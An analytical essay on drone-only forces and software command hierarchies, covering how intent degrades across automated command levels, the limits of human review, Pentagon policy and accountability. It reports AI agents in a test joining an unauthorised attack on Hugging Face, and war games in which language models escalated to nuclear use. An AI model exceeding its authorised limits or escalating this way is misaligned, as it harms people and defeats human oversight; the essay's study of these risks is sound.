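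The pace of software updates makes the problem worse. Ukrainian developers update drone software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine, so a Ukrainian drone would receive roughly 32 to 43 updates between editions. Petraeus and Flanagan therefore suggest that commanders publish provisional guidance and that doctrine writers work beside the units that test it.

But they also insist that concepts must come before technology, and the war in Ukraine doesn't fit that rule well. Ukrainian soldiers strapped grenades to reconnaissance drones because they had too little artillery. Volunteers built Delta before anyone had a grand concept for it. CSIS blames part of the American trouble on doing the opposite, starting with a grand concept and spending years pushing it down to the user. Even by Petraeus and Flanagan's own account, Russia has no coherent doctrine, yet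 it is adapting faster than any Western institution. The Predator shows that drones need trained people and an organisation around them, but not that generals have to write the concept first.

### The likely order of change

Petraeus and Flanagan expect drones to move from remote control to "autonomy from launch". A drone would adapt to events within limits set by its commander, and people could redirect it or call off its attack only while the link lasted. Whole formations of these drones would come next, followed by automated echelons, in which one program directs others. The table lists what has to work before each step and how an observer could tell that a force had taken it.

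| Step | Condition | Measurable sign | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone finishes an attack after losing its link | Target recognition that runs on a small onboard computer | Hit rate after the link fails | Routine for some types |
| Drone works alone from launch | Limits that crews can set in advance and test | People per drone in the air | Early examples; most strikes need three to six people |
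| Drones form an autonomous unit | Shared data and division of tasks under jamming | Share of tasks reassigned after losses without a person's help | A forecast, with human pilots still coordinating most attacks |
| Software directs other software | Reports that keep what matters as they pass upward | Share of orders between echelons that no person writes or changes | No published test with real vehicles |

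The steps could come in a different order. Software might assign tasks to human pilots before drones can fly alone, much as a taxi company's software sends out human drivers. Automation of narrow tasks may also skip a step. Ukraine's Sky Hunter software, for instance, directs small drones against larger Russian ones with little human involvement.

Counting people per drone is useful only if the count includes everyone. Suppose a force keeps 100 attack drones in the air and each flight lasts 30 minutes, so it launches 200 an hour. Under remote control with a crew of four for each drone, it needs 400 people. If the drones fly themselves and one person supervises ten, it needs 10 supervisors. But someone still has to arm and launch each drone. If this takes nine minutes, the force also needs 30 technicians, for a total of 40 people.

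Removing the supervisors too would save only 10 more people. About 97 percent of the total saving comes from replacing pilots and their crews, so an army that is short of people has a strong reason to automate flying but a weak one to automate command. If competition removes the commanders, it will have to be because software decides faster or better than they do.

### Mechanics and towns

Technicians are also the hardest people to replace. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, U.S. Army colonel Davis (2025) points out that more drones currently require more people to load munitions, adjust settings, update code and make repairs. He remarks that it is easier to replace a lawyer with AI than to replace a mechanic. Cheap attack drones avoid part of this problem because they are destroyed in use, but ground robots have to be recovered and repaired. If one in twenty of Ukraine's 800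 daily robot missions ended in a breakdown, 40 robots a day would need recovery, and light infantry can't drag a heavy robot back.

Holding ground is another difficulty for a drone-only force. Eric Wesley, a retired U.S. Army lieutenant general, argues in Modern War Institute's *Drones Are Not the Future of War* that drones can't seize ground, hold it or make a population submit. After every strike, someone has to cross the field and clear basements. Ukrainian infantry did this in the attack near Kharkiv once the machines had destroyed the defences. The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches 'Army of Robots' initiative* adds that soldiers have had to occupy and secure the ground even after assaults that used only ground robots.

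Wesley's argument is strongest against aerial drones. He himself suggests that autonomous ground vehicles could move forward first and draw the enemy's fire. Robots have taken Russian prisoners, so they can do more than destroy. They could probably hold a trench in an empty field, since the task is mainly to watch and shoot. One measure of progress would be how many days they hold a position without a soldier visiting.

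A town requires much more, because soldiers there search houses, settle quarrels, protect aid deliveries and decide whether a frightened man running towards them is a threat. Petraeus and Flanagan list dealing with the population among the decisions people should keep. An army could surround a town with drones and stop anyone from moving, but a government that wanted to govern the town would still have to send people.

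### Countermeasures

Success with a new drone rarely lasts. In 2022, Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 drones destroyed tanks, guns and ships, but better Russian air defences soon made them much less useful. One of the ten experts Hoffman and colleagues interviewed estimated that Russia developed an electronic countermeasure to each new Ukrainian attack drone within a month or two. Ukraine built an interceptor for about $1,600 that could bring down a Russian reconnaissance drone worth about $70,000. Russia then fitted some of its reconnaissance drones with extra cameras and software that steers them away from the interceptor.

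This race affects autonomy in two opposite ways. Jamming makes human control unreliable, which pushes both sides towards drones that can finish a mission alone, but decoys and false data do the most harm to drones that nobody is watching. The race also requires engineers to keep inventing countermeasures, so a force without people would need software that could invent new ones as well as use existing ones. Davis calls such competition a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Each side must keep changing, but not every change has to remove people.

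### Service culture and agreed limits

Armed forces can also resist the change. Davis writes that several senior U.S. Army leaders have played down cheap drones, and he blames sunk costs for part of the attachment to older weapons. CSIS describes a different kind of resistance, in which the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each continue to build their own system on or beside the Maven Smart System, even though the Pentagon made Maven the backbone of its shared command network in March 2026. These systems still have difficulty exchanging data, and a software hierarchy across the whole force would also need them to exchange orders.

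Culture would probably delay the change rather than prevent it, since a losing army changes its habits quickly, as Ukraine's had to. The new command would also create generals whose careers depend on drones and who would argue for more of them, though they might not argue for fewer human officers. Petraeus and Flanagan want the services to promote officers who are good at commanding software, which would keep people in command but change the skills they need.

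Governments could agree on limits instead. The Pentagon already has a directive on autonomous weapons, and security experts from both China and the United States have called for guardrails on military AI. In the example of the two armies, an agreement to keep human approval would leave each side with 50 points rather than 30, so both have a reason to sign. But each also has a reason to cheat, and cheating would be hard to detect because approval is a software setting. An inspector can count missiles, but he can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for permission, and its owner could change the setting overnight.

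Limits that other countries can observe would be easier to enforce. Two governments might agree to keep armed autonomous drones a certain distance from a border, since radar can detect a violation without anyone inspecting the drones' code. Such a rule would lower the risk of accidental escalation in peacetime. It would probably not last long in a major war, when the reward for cheating is greatest.

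### Whether drones will settle into a balance

Many naval writers expect drones to follow the course of the torpedo. Madsen (2021) recounts in *French Torpedo Development before 1914* that the Jeune École, a French school of naval thought in the late nineteenth century, put the torpedo at the centre of its strategy because it seemed to let a weaker navy challenge a stronger one. Steven Wills, of the Center for Maritime Strategy, notes that people then saw torpedo boats as a "game changer" for countries that couldn't afford large armoured warships.

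Open Forum's *The fate of Russia's navy does not invalidate ours* describes two ways navies responded. They fitted ships with small quick-firing guns, which within a decade gave fleets a good degree of protection near the coast. They also built torpedo boat destroyers, fast ships that screened the larger ones and became an essential part of every fleet. *Why navies still matter in the age of drones*, in ASPI's The Strategist, predicts that navies will absorb drones in the same way. Wesley makes a similar comparison on land, where the machine gun stopped infantry until the tank restored movement. He advises a counter-drone company, so he has an interest in predicting that countermeasures will work, but the history doesn't depend on his account.

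Hoffman and colleagues think the change is larger. They call drone warfare a military revolution because it has altered technology, weapons systems, operations and organisations, though they acknowledge that their ten interviewees are a small sample of Western military opinion. Their four criteria also fit a hybrid force, so a revolution in this sense could still leave people doing much of the fighting.

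Even if countermeasures came into balance with drones, armies wouldn't return to what they were in 2021. Navies countered the torpedo boat with the destroyer, which partly copied it, and some of the best defences against drones are other drones. If that continues, the share of machines at the front will keep rising even while neither side's drones have a decisive advantage. Infantry would probably become scarcer and move forward later, mainly to occupy ground and deal with civilians. This part of Hovhaness's forecast has the most evidence behind it. The torpedo is a poor guide to the rest of the forecast, because a torpedo could never do a captain's job.

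## Whether human directives at the top would control the force

Hovhaness's fifth premise is that a drone-only force would act with considerable autonomy but under high-level human directives. In the next paragraph of the Naked Capitalism column, however, he calls departure from human control an obvious danger of fully automated forces. He expects designers to work hard to prevent it but is unsure they will succeed, because future software will probably be adaptive and "self-generating".

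The difficulty of testing is a practical reason to share his doubt. Engineers test one version of a program, and a program that rewrites itself after every battle soon becomes a version that nobody has tested. An army could hold back each change until testers had examined it, but if each test took three months and updates came every two weeks, as they do in Ukraine, the army would fight with software about six updates old.

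METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cyber-security test had joined an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face. The incident shows that large numbers of agents can coordinate outside the limits people set for them, which matters for any force that runs many copies of similar software. One incident isn't enough to tell how often this happens, or whether military software with different training, tasks and safeguards would do the same.

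Software can also comply with its orders and still defeat their purpose. This is probably the more common danger, because a vague order is enough to cause it.

### One directive through six levels

Suppose a general orders a drone-only brigade to "secure the valley with minimal civilian harm". Six levels of software have to turn that order into movements and shots, and each level has to decide something the order doesn't specify.

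| Level | What it has to decide | A possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade | Whether "secure" means driving the enemy out or only denying them the road | It orders an assault where a blockade would do |
| Battalion | How much time and how many drones it may spend to spare civilians | It chooses the fastest plan |
| Company | What counts as harm | It protects the houses but closes the road to the hospital |
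| Platoon | How sure it must be that a building is empty | It treats an hour without movement as proof |
| Section | Whether the men beside a truck are fighters or farmers | It counts anyone near a known enemy position as a fighter |
| Vehicle | Whether to fire now or wait until a bystander has passed | It fires because its task has a deadline |

"Minimal" is the hardest word to interpret. A brigade that never fires may cause the least harm, but it doesn't secure anything, so the software needs a limit on how much delay to accept for each life spared. Suppose one plan takes six hours and would probably kill eight civilians, while another takes three days and would probably kill two. The slower plan takes 66 more hours and would probably spare six people, which is 11 hours per life. If the limit is ten hours per life, the software ranks the fast plan first, and if it is twelve, the slow one.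 Few generals would want to write that number down, but software that ranks plans by score will use one even if nobody chose it deliberately.

A fixed limit can fail too. If each platoon may risk one civilian death and the brigade has 48 platoons, 48 people could die without any platoon exceeding its limit. If the software counts deaths from drone video, it will miss people who died under a collapsed roof. A plan that destroys buildings may then score better than one that leaves them standing.

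Human officers receive orders just as vague. They fill the gaps using training and experience they share with the general, and they can ask him when unsure. Software could also ask, but every question takes some of the general's time.

Annett and Giordano (2025) state in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that AI systems cannot yet interpret intent accurately or judge the moral weight of consequences. They offer no test results for this, and language models have improved since. An army could test the claim by giving the same directive to experienced officers and to the software, then comparing their choices at each level of command.

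### How small errors add up

Such a test would produce a percentage for each level. Suppose each of the six levels preserves the general's intent 95 percent of the time, and that errors at different levels are independent. The chance that all six preserve it is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

On average, about a quarter of the vehicles would then act on a distorted order. Each level would have to reach about 99.1 percent for the whole chain to reach 95 percent.

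Real errors may not be independent. If all six levels run the same language model, a phrase that misleads one will probably mislead the others. In the extreme case, where they all err together, the intent survives 95 percent of the time instead of 74 percent, but in the remaining 5 percent no level disagrees with another, so nothing alerts anyone to the mistake.

Shared training data can have the same effect. According to ARI, an American advocacy group, the image-recognition part of the Maven Smart System had been trained mainly on data from American operations in Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Americans tried to use it to track refugees, but it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine. A program with a similar gap in its training data might mistake the valley's farm vehicles for military ones in every section at once.

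Reports can help superiors correct some errors. If each level's superior noticed and fixed half of its mistakes, the figure for each level would rise to 97.5 percent and the figure for the chain to 86 percent. But a report contains only what the node below has recognised. A section that mistakes farmers for fighters and kills them will report enemy dead, and its platoon will count that as a success.

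### How much one person can check

People could also look for such errors themselves, but the more decisions the software makes, the smaller the share people can check. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes a commander who has ninety seconds for each target that software recommends. At that rate, one person working without a break can review 40 decisions an hour. In the earlier example with a span of 16, each of the 273 nodes received 32 requests an hour, so reviewing all 8,736 requests would take 219 people.

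If people review only strikes, the workload is more manageable. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) cites reports of nearly 900 American strikes in the first 12 hours of the campaign against Iran. Two people could have reviewed them all in that time, spending ninety seconds on each. One European general told RUSI that he would like to identify 3,000 targets a day. Reviewing that many at the same rate would take 75 hours, or seven people on twelve-hour shifts.

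An army could easily find enough people to approve every strike if each approval took ninety seconds, but that is only long enough to read a recommendation. Checking whether a former barracks is now a school could take half an hour. At that rate, the general's 3,000 targets would need 125 people a day working twelve-hour shifts.

A strike is also the last in a long series of steps. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that by the time a person is asked to approve a strike, the software has already positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that restrict that person's choice. In the valley, the general might have to approve a strike on a house because the drones that could have surrounded it are an hour away. The paper adds that having a person approve every intermediate step would lose the speed that makes the software attractive.

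A NATO paper of March 2026 describes a related problem, in which commanders are confined to the picture their software gives them. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, argues that purely advisory tools can also narrow the options a commander sees and push certain targets to the top of the list. The commander then remains nominally in charge while choosing from a small set. A force could reduce this danger by giving its human commanders a few scouts that report to them directly, though the commanders would then have more to watch.

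A reviewer could also check a random sample of decisions. Suppose 1 percent of the 8,736 decisions made each hour are wrong, and the reviewer examines 40 decisions an hour and recognises every mistake among them. He has about a one-in-three chance of finding a mistake in any given hour, and a 98 percent chance of finding at least one over ten hours. By then the force has made more than 800 other mistakes. Sampling can therefore show that software is unreliable, but it won't stop most errors.

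*From Reliability to Fit*, published by the U.S. Army War College, cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that problems with human control can grow as AI improves. People who only watch displays lose concentration, and people who rely on software may lose the skills they need to judge it. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson (2023) expected faster machines to move people from approving decisions to supervising them, and eventually to leave people behind.

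Annett and Giordano propose building the commander's intent into the software in advance, so that human choices limit every automated decision. The general would not have to review thousands of decisions, but he would still face the difficulty of saying what he means by "minimal". The approach works best for limits that are easy to state and check, such as a ban on firing within 500 metres of the hospital.

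### Five seconds to decide

ARI wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

The five-second figure comes from research on how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. ARI says that people with less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation. Understanding improves noticeably up to about seven seconds and only slowly after that. ARI presents five seconds as necessary for human judgment but doesn't claim that it guarantees good judgment.

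ARI's own examples suggest that the five-second minimum would often be too short. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence crew shot down a British Tornado. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, and ARI concludes that in so short a time it makes little difference whether control is automatic or manual.

After the Tornado incident, the U.S. Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. In a second incident, a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" to prepare them, and the system automatically attacked another friendly aircraft. He either didn't know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure. A longer pause would have helped him only if the system had also displayed what the order would trigger.

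The main objection to the proposal is that it slows the force. The delay is small where other steps take much longer, since a five-second approval adds about 0.4 percent to a 20-minute targeting cycle. It is much larger if one person has to approve attacks by 1,000 drones individually, which would take 83 minutes at the same pace. Adding reviewers or approving whole groups would shorten the wait, but with group approval nobody would have looked at each target.

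Jamming is again a more serious problem than delay. ARI accepts that lost communications are the best reason for autonomy, but argues that autonomy is also most dangerous when communications are lost, because nobody can call the drone back.

ARI also wants suppliers to document the software's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before the Pentagon signs a contract. In the valley, this documentation might help more than the five-second rule. If the general knew that nobody had tested the software on farming country, he could forbid its use for classifying people there.

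### Language models in war games

Researchers have also tested how language models behave in top leadership roles, where one choice can start or widen a war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

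On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. Each model played 14 times, counting the game against its own copy twice. The table shows how often each model reached each of four thresholds.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
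|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 percent of all moves.

Deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour greatly. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the story. If the effect is real, it matters for directives, because military orders usually include a time, and a general who added "by dawn" might change the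 software's choices far more than he intended.

Reports of the results are confusing because they apply the same figure to different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses 95 percent for threats, while War on the Rocks, an American online magazine about military affairs, uses it for games with tactical nuclear use. Both can be right, since Payne found mutual signalling in 95 percent of games, and a game counts towards the tactical-use figure if either side used a tactical nuclear weapon. That figure can therefore be higher than any single model's rate.

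A more damaging criticism is that Payne's totals for the models include accidents. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate errors and unauthorised acts, and only the affected side knew. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism and counts 46 such accidents, about 7 percent of all moves. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars began this way, as Payne acknowledges, and without them its 14 percent in the last column would be zero. GPT-5.2 had still chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

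Other games have gone differently. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. At first the players avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson had expected more escalation and raised the stakes by giving one side tactical nuclear weapons. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether escalation in such games comes from the model, the scenario or the list of available actions.

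People escalate too, so a fair test needs human players for comparison. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), people and several models chose more severe actions in the second round of a crisis than in the first. The increase was largest for Mistral and smallest for Qwen, with people in between. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, cites studies in which models often responded more aggressively than people.

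Instructions can make a large difference. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested escalated. In the new version, a small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each action scored between −2 points, for steps such as opening peace talks, and 60 points, for a nuclear attack.

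The average score per country was 6.37. It fell by 48 percent when Elbaum and Panter reduced the randomness of the model's answers to almost zero, and by 57 percent when they instead told the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting. Nuclear attacks then disappeared. A short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 percent.

This is encouraging because the successful instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. But if so few words can halve escalation, a careless phrase might raise it just as easily. Elbaum and Panter tested only one model. As they acknowledge, they also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave up everything could have earned an excellent score.

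*The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026), a blog post, reports a broader objection by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie. They argue that war games are valuable because they show how people think under pressure, which a model's behaviour in a simulated crisis does not. That is a good reason not to replace human players, but it matters less to an army that wants to know what its own software would do. Such an army would still have to test the actual software with the actual directive.

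Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that human strategists already get advice from models. His games are about national leaders, so they can't show how a battalion node would defend a valley. They do suggest testing whether lower-level nodes ever give ground, because a node that never does, whatever its losses, would be a poor commander even without nuclear weapons.

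No test can yet show in advance whether human directives would control the force. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method exists for verifying that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A government would therefore have to rely on samples of the software's past behaviour, which may not cover the crisis it eventually faces.

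### Two automated forces react to each other

Escalation doesn't require an aggressive model. Suppose two automated forces face each other across a border, each with a directive to answer any attack firmly enough to discourage another. Both programs interpret this as sending 50% more drones than the enemy sent, and each reply takes ten seconds. One drone then malfunctions and attacks across the border. After two minutes, the twelfth reply contains about 130 drones. A minute later, the latest reply contains almost 1,500. An officer who needs five minutes to understand what is happening and telephone the other side is too late, though neither program has disobeyed its directive.

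If people had to approve each reply and took ten minutes each time, the exchange would take two hours to reach 130 drones. The rule would be just as bad, but somebody would have time to notice and change it.

Under a milder rule, in which each force sent 20 percent fewer drones than it faced, the waves would shrink and the exchange would end after about five drones in total. But this depends on accurate counting. If decoys or poor sensors made each force count 50 percent too many, each reply would be 1.2 times as large as the wave before it, and the exchange would grow again even though both sides could believe they were showing restraint.

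Accidents are also hard to identify. The Atlantic Council, an American research institute, warned in March 2026 that as military AI systems become more complex, armies will struggle to tell a system failure from foreign interference. If a drone malfunctioned and attacked the enemy, the force operating it might suspect that the enemy had taken control of it and so fail to apologise, while the enemy would know only that a drone had attacked.

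A high-level directive could include a limit, such as no wave of more than five drones across the border without a person's approval. In the example, the software would reach that limit after 40 seconds, at the fourth reply, and would have to stop until a person approved. In a real invasion, a force facing hundreds of drones could send back only five until someone responded. A government could reduce this disadvantage by applying the limit only to attacks on enemy territory and letting the software shoot down anything hostile over its own territory.

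## Responsibility and the power to refuse orders

A general whose brigade kills civilians can end up in court, and his officers can refuse an order to kill civilians. A court can't punish a program at a control node, and the program refuses only the orders its training or rules lead it to refuse.

### Who answers for a software captain

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 43 requires a country's armed forces to be under a command responsible to that country for its subordinates' conduct, and to have a disciplinary system that enforces the laws of war. Under Article 87, commanders must prevent violations, stop and report those that occur, and where appropriate start proceedings against offenders. Article 86 makes a superior liable for a subordinate's violation if he knew of it, or had information from which he should have concluded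 it, and did not do everything feasible to prevent or punish it. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts the principle. In 1945, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control his troops.

Suppose a general orders a drone-only brigade to clear the enemy from a river bank by dawn and to attack only military targets. The order is lawful. The software commanding one company detected armed men carrying sacks out of a grain store the day before, so it orders a section to destroy the building. The men have left, and thirty villagers are sheltering inside. A drone could have looked through the window first, but the software skipped the check to save time. Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, so the attack is unlawful.

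If a human captain had given that order, a court-martial could try him, and investigators could ask whether the general knew the captain was careless. If software holds the post, there is no captain to try, and Article 86 may not apply, because it covers breaches by a subordinate and a program that can't commit a crime may not count as a subordinate.

Marcus Schulzke argued in "Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility" (2013) that the chain of command solves this problem because it already divides responsibility among people at different levels. A machine's makers and its civilian and military superiors can therefore share responsibility for what it does. On this view, the general is responsible for putting the software in charge of a company, and he is to blame for the villagers' deaths if he knew that it skipped checks when short of time and gave it a deadline anyway.

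The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that there may be nobody to blame for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. It may be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the army about the software's limits. The more independently a machine acts, the less its commander can predict or control it, and the less fair it is to punish the commander. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, since a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

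The general's responsibility depends largely on what he knew. If nothing had warned him before the attack on the grain store, Sparrow's responsibility gap exists. After that attack, he has the kind of information that Article 86 describes, and if he leaves the software running unchanged, he is responsible for the next one. This reasoning is weaker if the software changes every two weeks, because each version may fail in a new way and the general can say each time that he had no warning.

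The general's information depends on testing and monitoring, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how uneven these are. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. A general who had read such a warning could hardly claim to be unaware of the risks. But three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their projects continuously after deployment. Without monitoring, evidence of a mistake at the grain store might never reach the general. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still add monitoring. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

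An army could close part of the gap by removing any general whose software makes an unlawful attack, just as navies often remove a captain whose ship runs aground, even if he was asleep at the time. Losing a command is a much milder penalty than prison, so it needs less proof of guilt, and it would give generals a strong reason to demand thorough tests. But if software under one general replaced the officers at all 273 control nodes, he would be the only one with a career to lose.

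Software has an advantage in preventing repeated violations, which is a large part of Article 87's purpose. Engineers can correct every copy after one unlawful attack, while punishing one captain may not change how other captains behave. Human chains of command often fail to hold anyone responsible. In 1968, American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 Vietnamese civilians at My Lai, and courts-martial convicted one lieutenant. But a software hierarchy would make a similar massacre easier to defend in court, because everyone could truthfully say that no person chose the target.

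### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates to November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It doesn't ban such weapons, but the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must follow the law of war. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request more instructions.

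Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the forces receive them. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or intended surroundings requires new approvals. Exceptions include supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at equipment, such as missiles, not people.

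The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment varies with the situation (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Just Security). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones, and called for a treaty and limits on waivers.

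For a software hierarchy, the directive's biggest omission is that it applies only to weapons. The program that chose the grain store might not need the approvals normally required for the drone that destroyed it.

By May 2026 the Pentagon itself wanted to revise the directive. Senator Joni Ernst complained at a hearing that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than it was designed to handle. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating" and expected it to change more often in future.

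On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. In a letter that month, Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and warned that the United States could lose bases or overflight rights abroad after an incident.

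The deadline was 3 September. There seems to have been no public sign of a new version since, although the Pentagon could have finished one without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision of the doctrine that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, and says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This doesn't strictly conflict with the doctrine's passage, which is about the future, because the official was describing current practice.

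The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" that exercises authority towards a lawful objective. By that definition a program can't be part of the chain, and if software fills every node below a brigade's general, the chain consists only of the general. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable "at every level of command", but that passage is about civil liberties, such as privacy and free speech, and does not mention the treatment of enemy civilians.

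### Whether command software is a weapon

CSIS wants the revised directive to cover software like the company commander in the example. Under the existing definition, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Bondar and Mande argue that software directing many drones will soon do this, so the definition should include any agent that can, whether it runs inside a munition or commands munitions from elsewhere. Otherwise the approvals would apply to the drone but not to the program that decides what it attacks.

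Tan would make a smaller change. He wants the Pentagon to keep its categories and explain how they apply, starting with the "specific target group" that a person may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. In his example, a brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It's unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, and whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the swarm then breaks the laws of war. Tan also wants the directive to cover AI agents that plan operations, and he accepts that autonomy may end up mainly outside individual weapons. He and CSIS agree on the problem and differ mostly about whether solving it requires a new definition.

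Horowitz and Kahn, two former Pentagon officials who worked on this policy area, distinguish more firmly between programs that recommend targets and weapons that attack them. They argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the two differ because people decide whether to attack a recommended target. That describes today's practice reasonably well, but in a software hierarchy no person makes that decision, so their reason for the distinction no longer applies.

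CSIS has the better case about the software company commander, but its wording covers both too much and too little. Bondar and Mande say that the directive should reach any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which would include a program that sends ammunition to the right battery. The definition itself requires selecting and engaging targets, so a battalion node could fall outside it by only ordering a company to clear the river bank by dawn and letting the company node choose the targets. The battalion node's deadline would still have contributed to the attack on the grain store. A rule written for software hierarchies would have to cover any program that gives orders to armed units, whether or not it names a target.

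Congress has considered a way to do this without calling the software a weapon. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House draft of the defence bill would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force. That would include a planning program at battalion level. But guidelines are weaker than the directive's approvals, and project teams may not follow them closely. In the Government Accountability Office's survey, four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.

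### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2016. The United Nations wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Tan attributes the failure to reach that goal partly to disagreement about what such weapons are. In October 2026, Horowitz and Kahn wrote that negotiators had only recently agreed on how to characterise the weapons, which falls short of a definition. They cite a September report in which Human Rights Watch said that calls for treaty negotiations were growing.

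By mid-October there was no treaty and no formal negotiations on one. The convention's members were due to take up the experts' work at a review conference in November. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a result, and the United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention without them, as governments did to ban cluster munitions, but the countries with the most advanced drones could then stay out. A government could also sign a treaty limited to weapons and still automate its captains' jobs, which raises the question that divides CSIS from Horowitz and Kahn.

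### Soldiers who refused

Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse orders that are plainly criminal. Their ability to refuse also limits what rulers can do at home, because a ruler who wants to shoot protesters or close a parliament needs thousands of people to help.

In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers with the help of paratroopers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle went on radio and television and forbade anyone to carry out the generals' orders. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, and many then refused to follow officers who had joined the coup, which collapsed within days.

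In May 1989, the Chinese government ordered Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Group Army, to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. He refused. A court-martial sentenced him to five years in prison. His army went in under other officers, and the troops who cleared the city in June killed hundreds of people and possibly thousands.

The conscripts in Algeria succeeded partly because there were too many of them for the plotters to replace. When a general refused orders in China, the government needed only to find another. Refusal protects civilians best when it is widespread, and a software hierarchy removes people from the junior posts where widespread refusal happens.

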